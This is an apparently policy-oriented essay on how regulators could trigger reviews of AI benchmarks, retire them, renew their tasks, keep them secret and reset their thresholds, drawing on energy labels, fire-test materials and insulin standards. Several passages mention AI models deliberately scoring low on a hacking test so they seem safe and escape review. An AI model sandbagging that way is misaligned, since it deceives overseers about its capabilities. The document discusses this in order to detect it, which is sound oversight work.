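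AI benchmarks wear out in much less than seven years. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced OpenAI's benchmark on August 13, 2024, and OpenAI withdrew its support 18 months later. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation after four and a half months, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 percentage points a month. A regulator that adopted such a test on a seven-year cycle would have a useful measure for less than one of those years.

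No single review interval would suit every benchmark, even within one field. SWE-bench Verified was close to its ceiling, and its best score rose by only 6 points in six months. Another benchmark that also tests the ability to change real software had plenty of room left during an overlapping period.

Officials also miss deadlines. The European Union set a deadline of August 2023 for revising a group of its energy labels. In June 2026, five were still "in preparation", according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). The Commission blames parallel work on a product database, court proceedings, the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, among other things. An AI agency would also face emergencies that could delay its reviews.

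Scheduled reviews are still worth having as a backup because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If models deliberately do badly on a hacking test, for example, their scores stay low enough to seem safe, and nothing else prompts the agency to review the test.

### The trigger for the European energy label

The EU's energy label grades appliances from A to G. Manufacturers respond by making more efficient products and dropping inefficient ones, so most products eventually reach the top classes. The EU used to deal with this by adding classes above A, up to A+++, which left shoppers unsure whether an A was good. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) restored the plain A to G scale, and its Article 11 specifies when the Commission must reset the scale.

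The Commission must review a label if it expects further technological progress and estimates that either 30% of the units sold in the EU fall in class A or 50% fall in classes A and B. Without the condition about progress, it could create a new scale with top classes that no product would ever reach.

Once the trigger is reached, the Commission must review the label but does not have to change it. It has 36 months to finish a study and present the results, with a draft of the new rules where appropriate, to a forum of national governments, companies, consumer organizations and environmental groups.

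A new scale must start with class A empty, and the Commission must expect most models to take at least ten years to reach that class. If the Commission expects technology to develop faster, it leaves both A and B empty. At the changeover, suppliers provide both the old and new labels for four months, and shops then have 14 working days to replace the labels on display.

Article 11 also covers a scale that is too hard. If a product group hasn't met either condition after eight years, the Commission must identify what, if anything, has prevented the label from serving its purpose.

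### How rescaling has worked

The first rescaled labels reached shops in March 2021. A product that had been A+++ could drop to B or C. In the Commission's survey, 63% of dealers found the relabeling easy or very easy.

Producing the new scales took much longer than introducing them. The labels the European Commission revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and later ones have tended to take longer. By June 2026, the Commission had revised six of the 15 labels.

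The new scales also aged at very different rates. Refrigerators, dishwashers and light sources have mostly spread across the classes as planned. But 90% of the registered washing machine models reached class A within six years of the review, while a quarter of electronic displays remain in class G. The Commission suspects that a preference for large, sharp screens is partly why. It had misjudged progress in both directions for machines that engineers understand well, and forecasts of AI progress are unlikely to be better.

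Another weakness is that Article 11's trigger depends on units sold, but suppliers only have to register their models, not report sales. Even with 90% of washing machine models in class A, the Commission needs outside data to tell whether the trigger has been met. An AI agency should choose a trigger that it can calculate from results it already has.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops sell stock with the old label for 12 months after a changeover, but it would not change the 30% and 50% figures or the 36-month limit. It would also make the tire label easier to update. The Commission says that label is out of date, and most of it can currently be changed only through a full legislative act.

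### A trigger for an AI benchmark

To adapt this procedure, an agency first has to decide which models to count. Usage is the closest equivalent of units sold, but cheap and older models may account for much of it, so the trigger would come late. Counting every released model would let a developer lower the share of models scoring near the top by releasing a few weak variants. It would be better to count only each developer's best model from the past year, using scores from the agency's own runs.

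Suppose ten developers qualify. The agency's hacking benchmark stops separating models reliably at a score of 90, and the best model scores 20 when the test takes effect. If the best score then rises by 7 points a month, as on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark lasts ten months. Work on a replacement has to start early enough to finish within that time:

trigger score = highest useful score − monthly progress × months needed for a replacement

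If a replacement takes six months, the agency has to start when the best model reaches 90 − 7 × 6 = 48. At that point the benchmark still looks perfectly healthy. The table gives the starting point for other rates of progress and lead times:

| Rise in the best score | Life of the benchmark | Six-month replacement | 12-month replacement | 36-month replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a month | 10 months | Start at 48 | Start 2 months before launch | Start 26 months before launch |
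| 3.5 points a month | 20 months | Start at 69 | Start at 48 | Start 16 months before launch |
| 1 point a month | 70 months | Start at 84 | Start at 78 | Start at 54 |

These figures assume that scores rise in a straight line. On the logistic scale, SWE-bench Pro's pace gives a life of 11 months and a trigger score of about 56 if a replacement takes six months, so the straight-line formula triggers replacement too early. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, found that some models had copied solutions from the software's change history, so part of the rise in scores was not real progress. This hardly affects when to schedule a replacement, because a test that models can cheat on also needs replacing.

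The agency also has to choose what share of models must reach the trigger score before a review starts. Under a 30% rule, it would wait until three of the ten developers had a model scoring 48 or more. If the third developer is two months behind the leader, the review starts in month six instead of month four. The replacement then arrives in month 12, two months after the old test stopped being useful.

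The energy label can wait until enough products score highly, because shoppers use it to compare ordinary products. For a hacking test, the most capable model is usually the main concern, so one model above the trigger score should be enough. A trigger based on the share of products above that score makes more sense for a benchmark that helps hospitals choose between products, because the benchmark remains useful while most of their scores differ.

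A new benchmark also needs room above the best current score, the equivalent of empty top classes. To last two years at 7 points a month, it would need 168 points of room, which a 100-point scale doesn't have. On the logistic scale, it could last that long only if the best model at launch solved fewer than one task in 250. Nearly every model would score zero on a 100-task test that difficult, and the agency would learn nothing about them for months.

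The solution is to include several levels of difficulty, with lower levels that measure today's models and one or two top levels that no model can solve yet. Someone has to show that the hardest tasks are solvable, because otherwise the top levels might stay unsolved however capable models become. That could happen with ExploitGym, where some tasks are probably impossible.

The eight-year check on energy labels suggests that stalled scores should also trigger a review. If the best score on a hacking test has been flat for six months while scores on similar tests have risen, the agency should check the answer key and look for models that are deliberately underperforming.

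### When a replacement takes longer than the benchmark lasts

Suppose a benchmark stays useful for 10 months and its replacement takes 12 months to build. Even if the agency starts on the replacement the day the benchmark takes effect, it will have no useful test for 2 months.

The new test may also be too easy by the time it launches. If its writers choose tasks on which the best current model scores 20, a year of progress at 7 points a month would add 84 points and take the best score past 100. They have to either write for the models they expect at launch, which is hard to do, or include tasks that range widely in difficulty.

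The energy label's timetable would be far too slow for this pace. A 36-month study that began in month six would end in month 42, when the old benchmark would already have been useless for 32 months. During those months, officials couldn't tell from the scores whether an improvement was modest or large.

An agency therefore has to start building the successor before the current benchmark takes effect. If each version takes 12 months to build and lasts ten, a new project has to begin every ten months, and successive projects overlap by two. With a 36-month process, the agency would need three or four versions in development at all times. Shortening the process would be cheaper, for instance by approving the test method once and letting the maintainer add tasks that meet it without a new rulemaking. Having a finished successor also helps because a leak can suddenly make the current benchmark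 unusable.

### Reviews after an event

The agency should review a benchmark immediately if its tasks leak, whatever the scores are. It should do the same if software that the test needs is withdrawn, or if an audit finds enough errors to move a model across the threshold. It should also review the benchmark when people begin using models in a way the test method excludes, such as the team of copies in the hypothetical hacking test, or when a model that scored low is involved in accidents or attacks.

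Outsiders often find these problems first. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index about three weeks before OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

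Outsiders can petition for a new appliance test. An AI agency should accept similar petitions and have to answer them within a fixed time, as the FDA must when someone asks it to recognize a standard. Developers could abuse this right by filing a petition whenever a test is about to flag their model. To prevent that, the test should stay in force during the review unless the agency suspends it and explains why.

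### Published criteria for retirement

After a review, the agency can keep the benchmark, repair it or retire it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for repair or retirement. Three are saturation, contamination and a high rate of errors in the answer key. Another is statistical bias, where the mix of items rewards a shortcut. If most cases in a fraud test are innocent, for example, a model can do well by always answering "innocent". The remaining grounds are that the task no longer matters (task obsolescence), that the test simplifies the real task in a way that no longer fits how people use models (invalidated assumptions), and that the test's words or labels have changed meaning (semantic drift).

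If a benchmark is biased or contaminated, the maintainer may need to retire only part of it, by removing or rebalancing some items. An obsolete task or a false assumption usually means retiring the whole test. If the answer key contains errors, the decision depends on how many there are and where they occur. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, an earlier study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined but in only 6.49% of questions overall, so a maintainer could drop virology and keep the rest.

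San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits, comparing their criteria to case law, which develops through precedent. Leaving the limits open suits researchers, who can ignore a retirement they disagree with. A developer with a legal duty needs more certainty, so an agency should publish numerical limits for the grounds it can measure, such as saturation and error rates, and give written reasons for decisions based on other grounds.

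San Joaquin and colleagues propose that a retirement notice identify the benchmark version, give the reasons for the decision and a timetable, suggest alternatives, and explain how to interpret past results. Developers should be able to appeal, and to argue for a partial retirement. Under the proposal, a public body can retire a benchmark that its creators have abandoned. For the EU, they suggest that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, publish lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and set a deadline for developers to update their published results.

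They also note that AI companies have little reason to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good. When a high score triggers a government review, companies would rather retire the test. Either way, companies should supply evidence about a benchmark's faults, but someone else should decide whether to retire it.

*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, treats retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life, after design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. To retire a benchmark, the maintainer tells users about the plan to retire it, archives the data, code and documentation, and marks it as retired. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria but included none for retirement, because they couldn't assess it in benchmarks still in use.

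Their other results suggest that many archives would be hard to use. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another four had a script that reproduced only some of them. If a developer challenges a fine two years later, the court may need someone to run the retired test again. An agency should check that a benchmark can be rerun before adopting it.

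### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired version of an earlier benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original, with three checking each task, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI also used such tests to assess risk. In its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without human help was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy.

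On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. One reason was that its audit had found 82 faulty tasks. In 49 of them, the tests required details of one specific solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

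Those faults alone might have justified only a partial retirement, since a maintainer can delete or repair 82 tasks. Contamination was harder to fix. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a task's faulty tests if they had seen the task before, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

The evidence supports the decision, though OpenAI competes on this benchmark and audited mainly the tasks that its own model had failed. The case for the successor, SWE-bench Pro, was weaker. OpenAI checked it for contamination and found less, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix from memory, but examined the answer key in detail only later. An automated filter then flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. A separate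 panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Both benchmarks broke because they took their tasks from old software changes, whose tests were not written to grade models.

When OpenAI retracted that recommendation in July, it didn't name another replacement. It asked the wider community to develop new benchmarks.

OpenAI's announcement could not remove SWE-bench Verified from public use, and other organizations have handled the benchmark in their own ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists it but labels it "Flawed". This is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary benchmark because researchers can still look up old results. A law would have to specify what the label means for a developer whose model is about to be tested.

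### What should apply until the replacement is ready

US appliance law favors keeping existing tests. When Congress rewrote the section on test procedures in 1987, it kept existing procedures in effect until the secretary of energy amended them. The secretary can determine that no adequate test is possible for a product, but must do so by rule and publish the reasons.

The EU's label for vacuum cleaners had the opposite outcome. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled it after the manufacturer Dyson complained that the official test used machines with empty dust containers and so didn't reflect how they perform in a home. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing a new label. Shoppers have managed without one, but a gap that long in a hacking rule would let several generations of models through without a review.

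Keeping a discredited AI test fully in force would also be a poor solution, because models below its threshold would remain exempt because of scores the agency no longer trusts. Under a better rule for the hypothetical hacking benchmark, a score of 60 or more on the retired test would still lead to a review, unless the developer showed with fresh tasks that leaked answers had inflated the score. A score below 60 would no longer exempt a model. The agency would instead rely on other evidence, and if it had none, it would review any model whose developer's previous model had needed a review.

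Once a test used for approval is retired, a supplier, such as one selling to hospitals, should still have to explain failing it, but passing it should no longer be enough to get a new product approved.

This arrangement would lead to some unnecessary reviews, particularly if the agency retired the benchmark because of saturation, since nearly every new model would then score above 60. It would also give officials more discretion than usual, which they might be reluctant to give up. The interim rule should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, with one extension allowed if the agency publishes its reasons and a date for the new test. If the agency misses that date, the law should require it to use the best available successor, even an unfinished one, and let developers contest the result.

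## Replacing test material and keeping it from developers

A regulator is less likely to need an interim rule if the maintainer replaces the benchmark's tasks a few at a time. The main difficulty is changing the tasks without changing what a score means. Fire laboratories and drug makers have the same problem when a supply of test material runs out, and even a test cigarette proved difficult to replace.

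### A standard cigarette for mattress fires

Since the 1970s, a US rule has required mattresses to resist lit cigarettes. A laboratory places 18 cigarettes on each test surface, and the mattress fails if any leaves a char mark longer than two inches. The rule specified the cigarette's length, weight and packing density but not its brand. Laboratories generally used unfiltered Pall Malls, which researchers had identified as the strongest igniters on the market.

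In early 2008 the manufacturer told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that it was switching to a version of the cigarette that tends to go out when nobody is smoking it. That version was useless for the test, because laboratories have to replace any cigarette that goes out early.

The rule had left out the property that mattered most, ignition strength, which is roughly the percentage of cigarettes that burn to the end on a laboratory surface. NIST needed a way to measure it for ordinary cigarettes, and *Modification of ASTM E 2187* (Gann and Hnetkovsky, 2009) provided one. The strength of old Pall Malls ranged from 35 to 95 depending on the year, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's final rule (2021). Laboratories had therefore been running tests of very different severity under the same rule.

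Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer (2011) acknowledge in *Revision of Ignition Source Specification* that nobody had data on the cigarettes of 1972. NIST therefore matched its standard cigarette, SRM 1196, to the oldest Pall Malls it had tested, which were also the strongest. Mattress makers objected that the test would become stricter, because about 90% of the new standard cigarettes burned to the end, compared with only 30% to 50% of the 2007–08 Pall Malls. The commission's staff replied that the original rule was meant to use a severe ignition source.

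When test material has drifted, it can be reasonable to match its replacement to either the original or the latest version, so someone has to choose. A benchmark maintainer would face the same choice if they had to replace an AI grader that had become more lenient over several updates.

SRM 1196 became mandatory in September 2012, more than four years after the Pall Mall changed. NIST had bought about ten years' supply in a single production run. Meanwhile, it looked for a substitute that didn't depend on tobacco companies. In *Investigation of Surrogate Smoldering Ignition Sources for Testing Soft Furnishings*, Gann, Bruns and colleagues (2015) considered electric heaters, hot metal slugs, charcoal and cotton. They couldn't show that any was equivalent, and recommended ordering more cigarettes.

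The supply of SRM 1196 ran out in late 2018, before NIST had a new batch. NIST couldn't find a company to make more, so it bought a close copy, SRM 1196a, and began selling it in February 2020. The commission's staff compared the two cigarettes on mattress materials and found equivalent patterns of passes and failures, within a margin of 35%. NIST used a margin of 5% in its own comparison, on uniform laboratory surfaces. The staff accepted the wider margin because real mattress materials vary more, but with a margin that wide they could miss a sizable change in how often mattresses fail.

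The commission concluded that the new cigarette was "safety-neutral", so manufacturers didn't have to retest existing designs. The amended rule took effect in July 2021. For about two and a half years, the rule had required a cigarette that NIST could no longer supply.

### A new burner for aircraft insulation

In 2003 the FAA began requiring that insulation in the lower half of passenger airplanes keep out a fuel fire for at least four minutes. It had designed the test around an oil burner made by a company called Park, which stopped production at about the same time. *Development of a Next-Generation Burner for Use in Testing Thermal Acoustic Insulation* (Ochs, 2009) describes the FAA's replacement, the NexGen burner. It uses compressed air and pressurized fuel instead of the old burner's electric motor, but the parts that shape the flame are the same or very similar.

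The engineers had to decide which properties of the Park burner to match. Its specification gave the flow of air into it, but much less air came out, perhaps because of leaks. They matched the speed of the air coming out, because that affects how quickly the flame gets through a material. They also matched the fuel flow and checked the flame's temperature.

In the first comparison, a NexGen burner and six Park burners at laboratories around the world tested the same three materials. The NexGen burner's results were similar to those of the FAA's main Park burner, but repeated tests on the same burner varied by 10% to 15%. Much of this variation came from the sample frame, which warped in the heat and which technicians clamped in different ways. With a better frame, the variation fell to 0.7% for the FAA's Park burner and 2.7% for the NexGen. Results for the same material then varied by about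 4% across five NexGen burners, some of which also went to Boeing or a French laboratory.

All of those tests used calibration materials. Ochs finally tried three kinds of real insulation on one Park burner and two NexGen burners. Two kinds performed well on every burner. The third was erratic on all of them, sometimes lasting more than six minutes and sometimes failing after 20 seconds. Similar results on both good and bad materials are better evidence that the burners are equivalent than similar results on good materials alone.

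The FAA accepted the new burner in July 2008, ten months before Ochs published the full comparison. The FAA's *Installation of Thermal/Acoustic Insulation for Burnthrough Protection* (2008) describes an equivalent method as one that gives the same results "for any material tested". The FAA also tells applicants to use either the old method or the new one in full unless they get approval to combine them, because a manufacturer could otherwise pick the easier parts of each.

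Ochs (2012), in *NexGen Burner Comparative Testing*, reports that a new internal part later made the replacement burner's flame more even and over 50°F hotter on average, yet materials took longer to burn through. The improvement had apparently made the test easier to pass. Benchmark maintainers should expect similar surprises and rerun the comparison after each improvement to a harness.

### Biological standards that keep the same unit

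The World Health Organization (WHO) has to replace reference materials that nobody can copy exactly. Two batches of a biological medicine can weigh the same but differ in effect, so doctors measure many such medicines in international units. A unit is the activity of a set amount of a stored reference preparation. When the stock runs low, laboratories in several countries test a candidate replacement alongside the old preparation. A WHO expert committee then decides how many units the replacement contains.

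The first international standard for insulin (1925) had 8 units per milligram. The second (1935) had 22, the third (1952) had 24.5 and the fourth (1958) had 24.0. The reference material became three times as potent, but a patient who needed 20 units still needed 20 units. NIST tried to make its new cigarette behave like the old one, whereas the WHO lets the material change, measures the difference and adjusts the number on the label.

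Small errors can add up over a series of replacements. If each comparison has an independent error of 3%, the typical error after four replacements is 6% (3% × √4). Comparing the newest preparation with several earlier ones reduces the accumulated error, if some of each is left.

The cigarette, burner and insulin standard examples suggest the same procedure. The maintainer specifies the property that matters, has several laboratories run the old and new material side by side, publishes the difference and then switches. The maintainer has to start this process while some of the old material is left.

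The maintainer of an AI benchmark also has to repeat the comparison on newer models. Two sets of tasks that are equally hard for today's models may not be equally hard for next year's models if developers have trained them on problems like those in one of the sets.

### Renewing the tasks in a benchmark

Suppose the maintainer of the hypothetical 100-task intrusion benchmark wants to replace 20 tasks. It first writes a specification for the new ones, covering the kind of weakness to exploit, the type of software, the number of steps, the tools available, the hours an expert would need and what counts as success. A specification that covers only topic and format would repeat the mistake of the mattress rule, which gave the cigarette's length but not its strength.

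Writers then produce perhaps 40 candidate tasks, because many will fail the later checks. The maintainer tries them on several reference models, which it runs on its own computers so that no outside company sees the tasks. The reference models should differ in ability and come from different developers.

Some maintainers select tasks that the best current model fails. This is a poor method if the model attempts each task only once. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, a maintainer who keeps only the failures will have a set that looks impossible, but the model will solve about half of it on the next run.

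The maintainer then screens the tasks for leaks and faulty answers. This includes searching public sources for the tasks and their solutions, and checking whether a model can solve a task without information that the task should require. An expert who hasn't seen the answer key also attempts each task. The grader should accept different correct solutions and reject plausible wrong ones, since audits of SWE-bench found errors of both kinds.

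After that, the maintainer chooses the 20 candidates that best match the outgoing tasks in difficulty and coverage. The results might look like this, with each figure the average number of tasks solved over ten attempts:

| Reference model | 20 outgoing tasks | 20 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Middling | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Strong | 15.2 | 11.4 |

A maintainer that tested only the first two models would conclude that the sets match. The strong model's drop of 3.8 tasks is far more than chance would explain, since the standard error of the difference is at most one task. Experts should check the new tasks that the strong model never solves, because some may have broken answer keys and others may be too hard for this batch.

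Replacing 20 tasks at a time in a 100-task benchmark limits how much scores shift if the new tasks are harder or easier than the old ones. If the new tasks are 5 points harder on average, a model's total score falls by 1 point, compared with 5 points if the maintainer replaces all 100 at once. But five such batches will also lower the score by 5 points, so it helps to compare each new batch with the original tasks as well as the ones it replaces. The maintainer can also use the 80 tasks that stay in use to link old and new scores statistically.

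With a new batch every two months, each task is in use for ten months. The maintainer should also keep a spare batch ready in case of a leak.

### How MLCommons plans to renew AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium, is building a system of this kind for AILuminate, its benchmark of whether chatbots respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. The prompts are private, and MLCommons holds some in reserve.

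In April 2026, MLCommons described its plans for a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which would replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working well. It is developing measures of four properties:

- Discriminative power is how well a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- Difficulty calibration shows how hard the prompt is compared with the others.
- Overfitting resistance is whether a prompt still works after developers have tuned their models to the benchmark.
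- Non-redundancy is whether a prompt adds information that other prompts don't provide.

MLCommons bases the measurements on item response theory, which includes the logistic curve used earlier to explain saturation. On that curve, the information a prompt gives about a model is *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of answering safely. A prompt that models answer safely half the time gives 0.25 units of information, about 25 times as much as the 0.0099 units from a prompt they answer safely 99% of the time.

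A prompt is a candidate for replacement when it distinguishes less well between models, when nearly every model handles it safely, or when its results start to correlate with those of other prompts. If models always pass or fail two prompts together, scoring both in effect counts the same thing twice.

Whenever MLCommons adds or retires prompts, the system would recalculate the balance of the whole set, including its coverage of the 12 hazards, range of difficulty and linguistic diversity. Any gap would become part of the specification for the next prompts. For example, if most of the retired prompts were about one hazard, writers would be told to produce more about it.

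The system is also meant to send ambiguous prompts to human reviewers. AILuminate uses AI models as graders, and they are least reliable on cultural nuances and borderline cases. MLCommons cites a 2026 study by Messing that attributes 44% to 61% of the measurement variance in safety evaluations to disagreement between graders over particular items. Dropping ambiguous prompts would make the scores look more precise, but would also remove many of the cases where safety is hardest to judge. MLCommons plans to report what share of the prompts has been checked by qualified people, and to record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why it is in the benchmark.

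Much of this is still a plan. MLCommons is building the first parts during 2026 and has promised a paper with the selection criteria. It hasn't said how far a prompt's discriminative power must fall before the prompt is replaced, and a regulator would need that threshold before relying on the system.

Replacing safety test prompts because every model passes them also has a drawback, since a new developer's model might still fail them and an established developer's next model might get worse. MLCommons could keep a small set of old prompts as a separate check that doesn't count toward the main score.

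MLCommons also wants to widen the group of writers beyond contractors to include staff, members' volunteers, approved members of the public and hired specialists. This should bring more variety, but more people will have seen private prompts.

### China's question bank

China's rules leave the test material with the developer. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. For an assessment, the provider samples at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The committee's October 2023 draft called for updating the bank at least once a month.

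A monthly update can leave most of a question bank unchanged. A provider that replaced 20 of its 2,000 questions each month would take more than eight years to renew the bank. A provider that maintains its own bank can also train its model on the new questions as soon as it writes them. Frequent renewal mainly helps if someone other than the developer writes the questions and keeps them private. Chinese regulators run their own tests before approving a service, which makes up for some of this weakness.

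### Blind testing at NIST

In a blind test, developers submit a model without seeing the test data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, which began in July 2026, works this way. Organizations supply a task and an unpublished dataset, developers submit models, and NIST scores them. The program is voluntary, and NIST (2026) plans to expand it over four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

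AITE opened with three tests that combine images and text, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognizing public safety events such as emergencies. At launch, NIST had results from only one example model. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

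NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these few tests may not carry over to new data and tasks. Blind testing makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but it doesn't make 641 trials on quantum dots representative of other tasks. A hospital buying an AI system would learn more from a blind test on its own patients' scans. The program could eventually offer tests like that, because it lets organizations supply data they can't publish.

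### What secrecy protects, and how items leak

Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and hides any unrepaired software flaws from attackers, unless the tasks leak. It doesn't prevent saturation.

A private task can leak the first time a tester uses it, because the developer can record anything sent to a model on its servers. MLCommons has agreements that let it send thousands of harmful prompts without setting off the providers' abuse detection. But such an agreement could show a provider which traffic is a test, so it should bar the provider from keeping the prompts or treating the account differently. For a test with legal consequences, running a copy of the model on the tester's own computers is safer.

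Scores also leak information about the test material. On a test of whether a picture shows an emergency, a developer could submit a dummy model that always answers "no". If the tester reports its accuracy, the developer learns exactly how many pictures show emergencies and can adjust the next model to say "yes" at the right rate.

Repeated submissions also let a developer benefit from luck. If a model has a 55% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks on any attempt, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run. If the developer submits it 20 times under different names, the best score will be about 64 on average, enough to pass an approval test with a threshold of 60. Where a high score triggers a government review, a developer would want the lowest score instead. A model with a 65% chance on each task would score about 56 on average in the worst of 20 runs.

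NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organization that submitted it. This makes it harder for a developer to submit many systems and hide the disappointing results, although the developer could still learn from them.

### Finding errors in hidden tests

When test material is secret, outsiders can't check the answer key. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public, but they had less chance to find the errors in FrontierMath, most of whose problems are private.

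Official guidance recognizes both needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators inspect a benchmark's items by hand where possible. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. An outside evaluator usually can't inspect items that the maintainer is keeping private. There are three main ways to ease the conflict:

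| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing past items | Retired tasks and their answer keys | Errors come to light after the results have counted |
| Limited feedback | Very little | Developers can't easily contest a score |
| Independent item audits | Current tasks, through the auditors | More people see the tasks, and the public has to trust the auditors |

Releasing retired tasks gives outsiders the most material to examine. If the intrusion benchmark retires and releases 20 tasks every two months, researchers can examine 120 a year and estimate how many of the current tasks are faulty. Developers will also train on the released tasks, so new tasks can't be slight variations on them. The maintainer should delay releasing any task that depends on an unrepaired security flaw, and it can't reuse released tasks to compare versions of the test.

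The tester can protect the current items by limiting feedback, such as by capping the number of submissions, rounding scores or telling developers only whether they are above or below the threshold. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed another method for machine learning contests, in which participants get a new score only if it clearly beats their previous best. This method suits a contest or an approval test, but not a test that triggers a review, because developers may be aiming for a low score.

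An audit can find errors before they affect anyone, and the auditors don't have to check every task. If 10 of 100 tasks are faulty and the auditors check 30 at random, their sample has a 98% chance of including at least one faulty task and will include three on average. Finding three would be a good reason to check the other 70. The federally funded research centers proposed as assessors could also audit a classified test.

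For the intrusion benchmark, the agency should use all three. Auditors would check a sample of each batch before its results count, developers would learn only whether their model reached the threshold, and the tasks would become public some time after they are retired. A developer that contests a result could ask the auditors to examine the tasks that decided it. If the developer's own experts need to see a task to argue their case, the maintainer should retire it afterwards and replace it with one from the spare batch.

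## Resetting the threshold when the test or its meaning changes

A new batch of tasks can turn out harder than the old one despite careful matching. If the threshold for a government review stays at 60%, fewer models reach it, and the rule becomes more lenient without anyone deciding that it should. The threshold can also become wrong even if the test stays the same, because changes in the outside world can change how much risk a score of 60% indicates.

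Converting a threshold to a new test mainly requires measurement, while changing its strictness requires deciding how much risk to accept. A regulator that does both at once should publish both steps. Suppose version 2 of the hypothetical intrusion benchmark is much harder, so that 60% on version 1 corresponds to 34% on version 2. The regulator also believes that networks have become better defended, so it sets the new threshold at 40%. If it announced only the change from 60% to 40%, it would seem to have tightened the rule, although 40% is looser than the equivalent threshold of 34%.

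### How appliance law keeps a standard equally strict

U.S. appliance law has a formula for converting a threshold when the test changes. Under 42 U.S.C. 6293(e), an energy secretary who amends an appliance's test procedure must determine how far the new procedure would change the measured energy or water use. If it would change the results, the secretary must amend the efficiency standard in the same rulemaking. The department tests a representative sample of products that "minimally comply" with the old standard, and their average under the new procedure becomes the new standard.

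Suppose refrigerators may use at most 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and a new test requires opening the door more often. Three models that barely met the old limit use 530, 550 and 570 kilowatt-hours under the new test, so the new limit is 550. The third model would fail, although it is no less efficient than before. To prevent this, the law treats models that met the old standard, and later revisions of them with the same energy use, as meeting the new one.

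Because the secretary has to make both changes in one rulemaking, the new test and the old standard should never apply together. An AI regulator needs the same safeguard. If one office can update the benchmark within days and another needs a year to amend the threshold, the rule will be too strict or too lenient for most of that year.

### Applying the formula to AI models

Suppose five models scored between 60% and 62% on version 1 of the intrusion benchmark, just enough to trigger a review. On version 2 they score 31%, 34%, 36%, 33% and 36%. The new threshold is the average of these scores, 34%.

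Two of the five models, at 31% and 33%, would no longer trigger a review. Under the appliance rule, they would keep the status they had under version 1. Keeping the old status is easy to justify for a refrigerator that uses slightly too much electricity, but it is riskier for an AI model that a developer may combine with new tools. It is also much harder to verify that a revised model has the same ability than that a revised refrigerator uses the same amount of energy.

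Five models also give only a rough threshold. Their scores on version 2 have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the average has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% range of roughly 31% to 37%. With only two borderline models, the threshold could be anywhere from 32% to 36%, depending on which two.

An unusual model distorts the threshold more. If the fifth developer had trained its model on tasks like those in version 2, the model might score 56% instead of 36%. The average would rise to 38%, and the other four models would all fall below the threshold. The median would still be 34%, so it is a better choice for a small sample. The regulator should also decide which models to exclude before it sees their scores on the new version, or it could pick the sample that gives the threshold it prefers.

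Borderline models are harder to find than borderline refrigerators. Efficiency costs manufacturers money, so many of them build products that only just meet the standard. AI developers usually want the most capable model they can make, and a new release may score 75% when its predecessor scored 40%. A regulator could use older models or checkpoints saved during training. It could also run a strong model with a low token limit, but that model may solve difficult short tasks and fail easy long ones, which makes it atypical in a different way from older models and checkpoints.

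Luck can bias the sample too. If most models score well below 60%, those that reach 60% in a single run will include several that were lucky. The lucky models will do worse on version 2 even if it is no harder, so the new threshold will be too low. The regulator can reduce this bias by choosing models using one set of runs and then running them again on both versions.

### Linking two versions through shared items

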